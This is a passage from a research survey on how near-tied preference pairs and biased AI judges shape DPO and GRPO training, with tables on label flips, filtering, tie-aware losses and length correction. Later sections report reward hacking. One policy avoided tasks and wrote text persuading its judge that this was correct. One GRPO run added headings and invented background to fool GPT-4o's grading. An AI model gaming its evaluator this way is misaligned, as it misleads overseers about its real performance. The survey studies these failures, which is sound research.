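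| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

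Flipping labels by length lowered accuracy more than flipping them at random, at every rate and with every method. With ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of labels by length lowered accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Accuracy under DPO rose when length-based flips increased from 10% to 20%, which suggests that differences of two or three points may be chance, but most of the gaps between the two kinds of flip are larger than that.

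Dr. DPO did better than ordinary DPO under random flips, but worse under length-based flips once they reached 20% of the labels. At 40%, it agreed with the test labels less than half the time. A likely reason is that methods of this sort give less weight to labels that clash with the rest of the data, as random errors do. But errors that all favour short answers form a pattern, and once the model has learned it, these methods give less weight to the correct labels.

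GAPO uses a different warning sign. It nudges the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. In a test with 20% random flips, 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth. With 20% of labels flipped, GAPO lost 1.9 points of accuracy when the flips were random and 8.5 points when they depended on length.

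The experiment is a limited test of near-ties because the flips could fall on clear pairs, where a wrong label contradicts a real difference in quality. A judge's mild preference for length would rarely reverse the label on such a pair. The bias also favoured short answers, so if the people who labelled the test pairs preferred long ones, part of the lost accuracy reflects that difference in preference rather than worse judgement of quality.

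### Dropping the close pairs

Developers who distrust near-ties can leave them out, as Meta did for Llama 3. In the noise experiment, Gao, Alon and Metzler kept a pair only if its better answer had at least an 80% chance of winning (a quality gap of at least 1.39 on the Bradley–Terry scale). This removed over half the data but still improved the policy at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise. It didn't help with random noise, which affects clear pairs as often as close ones. A much stricter cut left too little data and made the policy worse. Developers couldn't apply the same filter themselves, because it used the scores that determined which answer was truly better in the experiment.

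Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the gap more systematically. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and marked seven positions in the spread of scores: the lowest, the highest, the average, and one and two standard deviations (σ) either side of the average. They made a separate training set from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each set with DPO.

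When the winner was 2σ above average and the loser 2σ below, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%. When the loser was instead 1σ above average, it reached 34.63%. Cho and colleagues list 26.0% on the same benchmark for the Llama model before this training, and none of the 84 policies scored below the model it started from. Training on close pairs therefore seems to have improved the model less, but it did not make the model worse overall.

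The comparison changes the quality of the losing answer as well as the gap. When the loser is 1σ above average, training pushes the policy away from good answers. Choosing the lowest answer as the loser gave the widest gap but usually led to worse results than choosing one 2σ below average.

In these runs, the training loss barely fell when the winner was the top answer and the loser was 2σ above average. If ArmoRM's labels for those pairs had followed a simple rule, such as one based on length, the policy could have learned it and the loss should have dropped. The labels may therefore have been closer to noise than to bias, although DPO can also be slow to learn a real pattern.

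Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, into three parts by the gap between the ratings that language models had given the two answers in each pair. About half of the 61,000 pairs have ratings less than one point apart. The researchers drew 5,000 pairs from each part and trained a Llama-3-8B model on each sample with DPO. Performance fell steadily as the gap narrowed, with or without correction for length.

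Pang and colleagues suggest a cause that would do harm whichever answer the label favours, even with a perfect judge. DPO rewards a larger gap between the two answers' probabilities, so both can fall as long as the loser's falls further. If the winner's log-probability drops by 1 and the loser's by 3, the loss improves although the policy is now less likely to write either answer. This is called likelihood displacement, and it is more likely when the answers are similar.

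Their remedy is to train with DPO on pairs at least half a point apart, then have the policy imitate the winning answer in the remaining 7,387 close pairs and ignore the loser. They report better results than with ordinary DPO. If both answers in a pair are good, imitating either one is useful, so a wrong label does little damage. But a biased judge would still determine which answer the policy imitates, so the policy could learn the judge's bias toward length or formatting.

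Similarity in content seems to matter less than similarity in quality. Shen and colleagues compared reward models trained on pairs of answers with clearly different content with reward models trained on the same number of random pairs. Using the clearly different pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

### Conflicting advice on difficult pairs

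Two other groups reached opposite conclusions about which pairs to keep. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO and measured its loss on the other, then repeated this with new splits. They called high-loss pairs difficult. Across four models and two datasets, policies trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs outperformed policies trained on all pairs. With the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a Mistral policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO, though the latter figure came from an earlier paper.

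In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend keeping only the difficult pairs. They used a preference-trained Llama 3 model to compute a DPO margin for every pair, then kept the 10% with the lowest margins. The table gives length-controlled win rates for policies trained on that 10%, on a random 10% and on the full dataset.

| Dataset | Lowest margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
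|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The two groups rank pairs by almost the same quantity, because DPO's loss falls steadily as the margin rises, so the pairs with the highest loss have the lowest margins. But Gao, Li and colleagues took the margins from copies of the policy trained on the rest of the dataset, while Qi and colleagues used a separate, finished model. One group also compared the easiest half with the whole dataset, and the other compared a difficult tenth with a random tenth. The advantage in the table is only about one point, and a random tenth of the data did nearly as well as all of it, or better.

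Both rankings put pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels above near-ties. A pair the model cannot separate has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, while a pair it ranks opposite to its label, with a margin of −2, has a loss of 2.13. Qi and colleagues justify their choice by pointing out that pairs with margins near zero have large updates, but they order pairs by signed margin, so the negative ones come first. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite reward models that disagree with 21% to 37% of preference labels. If the Llama 3 model disagreed with labels anywhere near that often, the selected tenth contained only pairs it ranked opposite to their labels, and no near-ties.

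| Work | A pair is "difficult" when | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Li and colleagues | the label contradicts what other pairs taught the model | copies of the policy trained on half the data |
| Qi and colleagues | the label contradicts a finished model | a separate Llama 3 model |
| Pang and colleagues | the two ratings are close | language models that rated the answers |
| Xiao and colleagues | the two reward scores are close | the ArmoRM reward model |

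Only the last two definitions come close to a near-tie. Gao, Li and colleagues checked the overlap and found that the gaps in GPT-4's ratings and in ArmoRM's scores differed little between easy and difficult pairs. Length did not clearly distinguish easy pairs from difficult ones either.

Some of their most difficult pairs look like a judge's mistakes. One prompt asked for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The label favoured an answer that went on to describe the coastline at length over one that returned only the punctuated phrase. The shorter answer is plainly better, so this is a wrong label on a clear pair. Other difficult pairs involved arithmetic or translation and had correct labels.

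Dropping pairs that are merely hard can make the trained model worse. The Mistral policy trained on the easiest half scored 14.5% on a school mathematics test, compared with 30.4% for ordinary DPO, though part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Training on the easiest 60% instead brought the score back up to 28.6%. Larger models also benefited from more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

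### Marking ties as ties

A developer can also tell the model that neither answer is better. The Bradley–Terry model has no room for this outcome, but statisticians have long had versions that do. In the Rao–Kupper model, an answer must be ahead by more than a threshold *t* to win:

P(longer wins) = σ(*d* − *t*)
P(shorter wins) = σ(−*d* − *t*)
P(tie) = 1 − P(longer wins) − P(shorter wins)

Here *d* is the model's score for the longer answer minus its score for the shorter one. With *t* = 1, two answers with equal scores tie 46% of the time, and answers 4 points apart tie 4% of the time. Putting DPO's margin in place of *d* gives a form of DPO that accepts ties. The push from a tied pair works out as

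push towards the longer answer = P(shorter wins) − P(longer wins)

The push is zero when the two scores are equal. If the model has come to favour the longer answer, the push is negative and moves the scores back together.

| Model's current lead for the longer answer | Hard label for the longer answer | Pair dropped | Pair marked as a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.20 |
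| 2 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.68 |

Dropping a tied pair only keeps its own label from adding to the bias. Marking it as a tie also counteracts any preference for length that the model has learned from other pairs. A soft label of 50% does the same with ordinary DPO, but less strongly (−0.12 and −0.38 in the last two rows). Tied pairs of different lengths also make it possible to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality, which ordinary comparisons do not.

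All of these methods depend on knowing which pairs are tied. A judge strongly biased toward markdown will miss a tie between a formatted answer and a plain one. Strict instructions can cause the opposite error, as when GPT-5.5 stopped detecting that one answer lacked a reasoning step. Marking such a pair as a tie trains the model to treat the flawed answer as equally good.

### Relabelling with people or other models

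Flipping labels based on another model's judgments has had modest results. Gao, Li and colleagues tested a version of DPO that flips any label that conflicts with ArmoRM's scores. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. Flipping the 40% of pairs with the highest loss did not help, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main problem. That test can detect wrong labels but not arbitrary ones, because when two answers are equally good, flipping a randomly chosen label produces another arbitrary label.

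Human labels did better in RLTHF, where adding a few to GPT-4o's labels and then relabelling with a reward model clearly improved the policy on dialogue. Most of the pairs sent to people were ones where a reward model's scores suggested that GPT-4o's label was wrong. A reward model trained on a judge's labels can flag the judge's occasional errors, because they contradict the rest of the data. It is less likely to flag labels that result from the judge's bias, because it has learned the same bias. Sending people the pairs that a reward model flags could therefore fix many errors but leave biased near-tie labels uncorrected.

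Having people relabel the near-ties would replace the AI judge's consistent bias with something closer to noise, since human choices on the closest pairs in Llama 2's data were almost unpredictable. That could reduce drift in the trained model's style, but each label would provide very little information about quality for its price.

A cheaper option is to ask several AI judges and discard the pairs on which they disagree. Whether this helps depends on whether the judges are biased in the same direction. Suppose two judges label exact ties independently, and each picks the longer answer 62% of the time. Both pick the longer answer on 38% of pairs and the shorter one on 14%. The longer answer therefore wins 73% of the remaining pairs, so the filter has strengthened the bias. If the second judge instead picks the shorter answer 62% of the time, the remaining pairs split evenly between longer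 and shorter answers.

In Soumik's test, some judges preferred longer answers and others shorter ones, but all preferred markdown to plain prose. A panel of those judges would cancel some of the length bias and strengthen the formatting bias. When two answers are nearly tied, agreement among judges is weak evidence that one is better, though it is good evidence when the difference is clear.

### When the judge also measures the gap

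Filters, tie labels and routing all need an estimate of how close two answers are in quality, and that estimate usually comes from the judge or from a model with similar biases. A biased judge's estimate is the true gap plus its bias. Suppose the judge adds 2 points for markdown, about what Soumik's results imply for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If two answers are equally good but only one uses markdown, they appear to be 2 points apart, and the filter keeps the pair as a clear win. If the plain answer is better by 2 points, the two appear tied, and the filter removes the pair.

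To work out the effect on a whole dataset, suppose that longer and shorter answers are equally good on average, that true quality gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and that a threshold judge labels every pair. The filter then keeps only pairs whose measured gap is at least 1.39, the cutoff from the noise experiment.

| Judge's bias towards longer answers | Labels for the longer answer, before and after filtering | Wrong labels, before and after filtering |
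|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% → 66% | 10% → 0% |
| 2 | 84% → 93% | 34% → 18% |

Filtering reduces the number of wrong labels in both biased cases, which may be why it so often raises benchmark scores. It also leaves a dataset in which longer answers win more often. Filtering removes exact ties only if the judge's bias is smaller than the cut. It removes all of them at a bias of 0.5 but none at a bias of 2, where each stays in the dataset labelled as a win for the longer answer. The cut of 1.39 would be large enough for the strongest recent judges on empty elaboration, where their estimated bias was 0.14 or less, but not for the small Llama model, whose estimated bias was 1.78.

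AI judges also evaluate most of these methods. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-5 supplied many of the win rates above, and an evaluator that shares the labelling judge's bias can miss the harm. Length-controlled scores remove one such bias, which matters here because Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers. On Mistral, ordinary DPO scored higher with the length correction than without it (15.1% against 12.5%), while training on the easiest half scored lower (27.1% against 28.9%). Training on the easiest half still beats ordinary DPO by 12 points after the correction, but the correction does not account for headings, citations or a confident tone.

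This problem affects the comparison between random and length-based flips less, because Cho and colleagues chose which labels to flip and scored the policies on labelled dialogue pairs, without an AI evaluator. The comparison is good evidence that errors in a consistent direction do more harm than scattered ones, at least when they affect clear pairs as well as close ones.

The finding that a policy learns less from close pairs under DPO is also fairly well supported, because Xiao and colleagues and Pang and colleagues measured closeness with different models and both found this after correcting for length. It supports dropping near-ties or giving them less weight when a dataset has plenty of clearer pairs. The result that no choice of pairs made a policy worse than its starting model is narrower. It rules out a collapse in overall win rate, but a policy can beat its starting model and still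 have become wordier or more confident than its accuracy justifies.

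## How much of a judge's bias reaches the trained model?

A biased label does harm only if it changes what the policy writes. The reward model may learn more or less of the bias than the labels contain, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to its starting point. In experiments, some trained policies have shown only a slight bias, while others have done little except exploit it.

### What the KL penalty allows

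Training with a KL penalty of strength β has an ideal end point:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Answers with higher rewards become more likely, and a given difference in reward has a larger effect when the penalty is weaker. DPO aims for the same result, with the same constant β.

Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, length has nothing to do with quality, and the reward model adds a bonus *b* for every token. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(*b* × length / β) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved by

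shift in mean length = *b* × *s*² / β

With *b* = 0.001, *s* = 100 tokens and β = 0.1, the shift is 100 tokens. Halving β doubles it.

| KL penalty β | Shift in mean length | New mean, starting from 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 tokens | 325 |
| 0.2 | 50 tokens | 350 |
| 0.1 | 100 tokens | 400 |
| 0.05 | 200 tokens | 500 |

The bias in this example is tiny. If two equally good answers differ by 100 tokens, the longer one gets 0.1 more reward, so under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 52.5% of the time. A researcher would need about 3,100 comparisons to detect that reliably. Yet after training with β = 0.1, the policy's answer would be longer than the starting model's 76% of the time.

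For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as markdown, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(*b*/β). The judge in the first section had a bias of 0.5, which multiplied the odds of its verdicts by 1.65. With β = 1, the policy would multiply the odds of the feature by the same factor. With β = 0.1, it would multiply them by 148, enough to raise the share of answers with markdown from 20% to 97%.

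Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general rule. Under weak optimisation, the average of any feature changes by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β. The covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together among the starting model's answers. It includes any real link between the feature and quality, so if each extra token lowered quality by as much as the bias rewarded it, length would not change at all. For a feature that an answer has or lacks, the covariance is

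*p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

where *p* is the share of answers that have it. A feature found in 1% of answers therefore grows about 25 times more slowly at first than one found in half of them. Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with users' false beliefs, and found that gaps in reward caused drift in every configuration they considered.

The length example also simplifies. Real answer lengths are skewed, a bonus for length probably levels off in very long answers, and training often stops before it reaches the ideal policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that two reward models can rank all answers identically and still produce different policies if their scales differ, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, so its β cannot be used directly in the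 formula.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same reweighting to human raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. In their example, the shift raises the preference for one answer in an evenly matched pair from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With β = 0.1, that would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3. They present this as an audit framework and state that nobody has yet measured how large the effect is in real systems.

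### A planted preference that mostly faded

The best evidence for weak transmission comes from research on privacy. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could tell that a company had trained a model on private documents. The researchers put a rare marker in the documents of 1% of the training examples. When the marker was present, the simulated feedback slightly favoured answers containing a meaningless pattern, such as a string of capital letters. These patterns did not count towards the feedback's assessment of quality, so this preference was pure bias.

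They fitted reward models to the feedback, then used those models to train small policies of 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. For each of two tasks, they trained 50 policies with access to the documents and 50 without, as a control.

| | Question answering | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for the pattern when the marker is present | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Rise in the policy's log-probability of the pattern | 0.08 | 0.12 |
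| Ratio of the second to the first | 16.7% | 22.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens a reward model's biases. In this experiment, the policies became only 8% to 13% more likely to write the pattern when the marker was present. In about a third of the policies trained on the documents, the effect was too small for the audit to detect.

But the ratio divides a change in log-probability by a number of reward points, so it is not really the fraction of a bias that gets through. If the reward model multiplied all its scores by ten, standard GRPO would train the same policy, but the ratio would be a tenth as large.

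The KL penalty also seems too weak to explain the small effect. The GRPO runs used a β of 0.04. If we ignore GRPO's rescaling, the ideal policy's log-probability would rise by about 0.48 / 0.04 = 12, or until the pattern appeared in nearly every answer. The log-probability actually rose by 0.08, so training stopped far short of that. Training made only one pass through the data, and 99% of the examples had no marker.

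The policy would also hardly ever write the pattern unprompted, and reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes, so the researchers added an explicit instruction to the training prompts to make the pattern appear. Length, by contrast, varies in almost every group of answers, so the experiment may understate how much of a length bias would reach a policy.

The effect also grew with the share of planted examples and nearly vanished at 0.1%. Near-ties can make up a much larger share of a preference dataset, so their combined effect may not be as small. Standard task scores were the same with and without the planted examples, which suggests that ordinary benchmarks could miss a drift of this size.

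Two answers that differ only in the pattern would be a near-tie, but in this experiment each answer was approved or rejected on its own. The results therefore show how a bias passes through training in general, but not what close pairs contribute.

### A few hundred near-ties that changed a reward model

*From Lists to Emojis* tests close pairs more directly. Its researchers took UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than one point and removed every pair that contained the formatting under study. They then added a small number of artificial pairs in which the two answers were identical except that one used bold type or a list, and the formatted one was always labelled as better. These pairs were therefore near-ties, with labels like those of a threshold judge.

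The table shows how often the resulting reward model scored the formatted answer higher on 200 test pairs with matching content.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. None of the clear pairs contained the formatting, so they could not counteract the bias by teaching the reward model that formatting was irrelevant. In ordinary data, the losing answer would have the formatting in some clear pairs, so the same number of biased near-ties would probably have less effect.

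The researchers then trained policies against a reward model trained on both kinds of planted pairs. They used one round of DPO, three rounds of DPO with new answers each time, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
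| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

All three methods used the same number of prompts, but bold type became far more common when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. The covariance rule helps explain this. Bold type was so rare at first that few comparisons involved it, but each round made it more common, which gave the next round more bold type to reward. The researchers also replaced the frozen reference model after each round, so the KL penalty limited only how far the policy moved from the previous round's policy. In the ideal case, three such rounds produce three times the drift of one, so the 100-token shift in the worked example would become 300 tokens.

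The formatting drift came with a higher win rate and little change in most other test scores. Some of that increase may reflect bias, because the length correction does not account for bold type. When GPT-4 Turbo compared answers that were identical except for bold type, it chose the bold version 80% of the time and called nearly all the rest ties.

The experiment does not show how much of the drift came from the planted pairs, because the researchers did not repeat these runs with a cleaner reward model. They list a similar policy, trained elsewhere with an ordinary reward model, that used bold in 41.5% of its answers. In a separate set of DPO runs, the reward model without planted pairs also increased bold type and lists, although the planted pairs increased them further. These results are therefore good evidence that consistently labelled near-ties can create a bias in a reward model,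 and that policy training amplifies formatting preferences, whatever their origin.

### High agreement with a better judge did not prevent exploitation

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* examines what happens when a policy optimises hard against a judge that seems accurate. The reference judge, a large model called gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. The researchers then trained three policies against the small judges with GRPO, and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

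Most policies trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top score of 9 from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Agreement with the reference judge did not predict which judges would fail. The table shows agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

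| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
| The same, given a scoring guide for each prompt | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion parameters | 85.9 | reached high levels |
| Reasoning, 8 billion parameters | 89.3 | reached high levels |
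| Reasoning, 8 billion, not trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | did not reach high levels |

One likely reason is that the researchers measured agreement on ordinary answers from other models, while the policies learned to write kinds of answers that were not in that test. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a related problem, in which a reward model still ranks answers accurately but a spurious preference for length distorts the sizes of its rewards. Accuracy tests miss this distortion because they measure only the ranking, while the policy also learns from the sizes of the rewards.

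The high scores in the lower half of the table were not a success either. The researchers read 100 answers from a Llama policy trained against the smaller reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently avoided the task and wrote text meant to persuade the judge that avoiding it was the right response. The reference judge gave such answers high marks even though its instructions warned against text written to win a good score. GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, also scored them highly. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3.

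The researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the largest non-reasoning judge, and the policies exploited the judge every time. The ideal-policy formula suggests why. Always writing an answer that the starting model would write once in a billion attempts incurs a penalty of β × ln(1,000,000,000), which is 2.1 reward points at β = 0.1. An exploit that raises the score from 5 to 9 gains more than that. GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figures, but a penalty that limits gradual drift can still permit a rare answer with a very high reward.

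In this failure, the judge got clear comparisons wrong, since a reader would see at once that an answer that avoids the task is worse than one that attempts it. Near-ties are therefore not the main cause. The judge's small preferences on close pairs may have led the policies towards the exploit early in training, but the published results do not show this.

### One run in sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) is a case study of an exploit that appeared by accident during training. Su trained four models with GRPO, each on four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. In 12 of them, GPT-4o supplied some or all of the reward by comparing each answer to a factual question with a reference answer and marking it correct or not.

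One of these runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards only for factual questions. The model showed little change for about 400 steps. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of questions outside the training data, then rose from about 5% to 95%, as judged by GPT-4o. Su suspected a problem and checked whether the model's answers contained the reference answer. The table shows results for a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training. The exploiting model's judged accuracy was lower on this sample than on the training curve.

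| | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The model had learned to add headings, bullet points, bold type and a section of invented background to its answers. GPT-4o graded 95–97% of these answers the same way in all five repeats, so the errors came from a stable preference, not chance.

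Su then had GPT-4o add similar formatting to answers from the other runs without changing their content, which raised those runs' judged accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Reformatting the exploiting model's answers raised its score by 10 points on SimpleQA but lowered it by 4 on HotpotQA, the dataset it had trained on. When a newer model did the reformatting, the exploiting model's scores fell slightly on both datasets, while the others gained 12 to 17 points.

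The other runs were normal even though GPT-4o would have rewarded the same formatting from them. A judge can therefore have a strong bias that most policies never learn to exploit, at least in runs of this length. Four of the normal runs received no rewards from GPT-4o, so training gave them no incentive to exploit its bias. Of the 12 runs that GPT-4o did reward, one exploited it, which is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to 38%. That run was one of four trained only on factual questions.

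If most runs are unaffected and an occasional run goes badly wrong, a comparison of two or three policies will usually find no harm. The average over many runs would also be a poor description of any single run.

Near-ties may have contributed here. The model got most questions wrong, so many groups of answers to the same question would have contained no correct answer. The answers in such a group are tied in accuracy, and an unbiased judge would give them all zero. If GPT-4o accepted one because of its formatting, GRPO would turn that mistake into a large advantage for the formatted answer. This fits the long flat period followed by a sudden rise, since the exploit would spread slowly until it was common enough to appear in most groups. Su does not report the rewards within groups, so this explanation is untested.

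Su later replaced GPT-4o's long grading instructions with a short prompt to check only whether the answer matches the reference. The exploit did not return in many later runs, although those runs also used different models and data. Changing the prompt was easy, but the short prompt needs a reference answer, which most open-ended tasks lack.

### What happens when developers remove the length bias

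Correcting the rewards and training again gives a more direct estimate of the damage. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this for length in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They fitted a smooth curve of reward against length to a large set of scored answers, then subtracted the curve from the rewards. The corrected rewards had almost no correlation with length. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one ordinary processor and required no new labels or retraining of the reward model.

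They tested the correction with two policies, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the reward model scored five answers from the policy, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO. The table gives the results with original and corrected rewards. The last two columns are average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

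| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, original → corrected | Answer length in characters, before training | Answer length, original → corrected | Benchmarks, before training | Benchmarks, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 41.8% → 51.4% | 1,967 | 2,404 → 1,867 | 62.7 | 60.5 → 61.9 |
| Llama, GRM | 41.0% → 50.5% | 1,967 | 2,438 → 1,858 | 62.7 | 60.9 → 61.8 |
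| Gemma, FsfairX | 62.8% → 69.5% | 1,521 | 2,365 → 1,798 | 63.7 | 58.9 → 60.8 |
| Gemma, GRM | 63.2% → 70.5% | 1,521 | 2,106 → 1,780 | 63.7 | 55.3 → 58.3 |

With the original rewards, answers became 22% to 55% longer. With the corrected rewards, Llama's answers became slightly shorter than before training and Gemma's grew by less than a fifth. The correction also raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points. All the policies had already improved a good deal with the original rewards, so the bias prevented roughly a third of the available improvement.

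The benchmark scores are more independent evidence because most of the tests have fixed correct answers. Training lowered the scores in every case, and the correction recovered between a third and two thirds of the loss. A length bias can therefore reduce accuracy on tasks where length should not matter, although the difference here was only 1 to 3 points.

Some of the 7 to 10 point gain in win rate may come from the change in answer length, because the statistical correction evidently does not remove all the influence of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that telling one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

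The method also assumes that length and true quality are unrelated. If longer answers are better on some task, subtracting the curve removes a justified preference along with the bias, as happened with the news summaries in the first section. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the curve, but choosing how much to subtract requires some knowledge of how much of the preference is justified.

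A simpler correction, subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character, did nearly as well, raising the win rate by 3 to 8 points. Other corrections had greater drawbacks. In *From Lists to Emojis*, deleting every pair with bold type or lists removed 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat questions from 71.4% to 64.4%. Having the reward model score quality and formatting separately avoided that drop in accuracy and nearly eliminated its preferences for bold type and lists, but required retraining the model.

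Developers can make each of these corrections only if they know which feature to correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias redirects training pressure towards others, so a policy that can no longer gain from length might use more headings or a more confident tone. The length correction is easy to make, which is a good reason not to leave that bias in place, but this is little evidence that developers can easily correct biases nobody has measured.

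The correction is only partly about near-ties. It can reverse the order of two answers only if the difference in their corrected scores is smaller than the length bonus that had separated them. The reversed pairs are therefore all close calls if the bonus is small, but they can include pairs with a clear winner if the reward model is strongly biased. Huang and colleagues do not report how much of the gain comes from each kind of pair. The correction can also change which two of the five answers form the training pair.

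### Why it is hard to isolate near-ties

Near-ties in the training data can cause drift even on prompts where the policy's answers differ widely in quality. If a reward model learns a bonus for length from near-ties, it adds that bonus to every answer it scores. The drift formula includes the size of the bonus but not the spread of quality among the policy's answers. As long as length and quality are unrelated, the ideal policy's answers therefore grow longer by the same amount whether they are nearly tied or far apart in quality.

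Near-ties among the policy's answers do matter when a judge's rewards go straight into GRPO. As in the earlier GRPO example, a fixed bias then has more influence if the answers are close in quality.

When all the answers come from one policy, they become closer in quality during training. At the same time, their length and formatting shift, and the policy moves further from its starting model. If drift speeds up late in a run, the cause could be more frequent near-ties, a feature that has become common enough to reward, or the policy exploiting a weakness in the judge.

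Replacing the judge does not separate these causes, since a different judge also changes the labels on clear pairs. Removing the close pairs leaves less data and a wider average gap in quality between answers, and both can affect the policy even if the judge has no bias. The planted pairs in *From Lists to Emojis* come closest to isolating the effect of near-ties, because the researchers controlled both the closeness of the answers and the direction of the labels. But they did not train a comparison policy on the same pairs with balanced labels, so we don't know how much of the policy's drift the planted labels caused.

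## What experiment would measure the harm done by near-tie labels alone?

No published study seems to have changed only a judge's labels on near-ties, retrained the policy and measured the difference. A few come close, but each lacks something a decisive experiment would need.

### The closest existing studies

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose answers had exactly equal scores. They were testing a training method that estimates whether each label is right, reversed or an arbitrary choice between equals, and adjusts the update to match. The policy trained by their method beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the same data 58.3% of the time with no pairs replaced, and 68.5% of the time with 30% replaced.

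Ordinary DPO therefore seems to perform badly when ties are given forced labels. But the researchers compared the two methods only with each other, so we don't know how much worse DPO became. Each replacement also removed an ordinary pair. Nothing suggests that the new labels favoured any feature, so this is closer to a test of noise than of bias.

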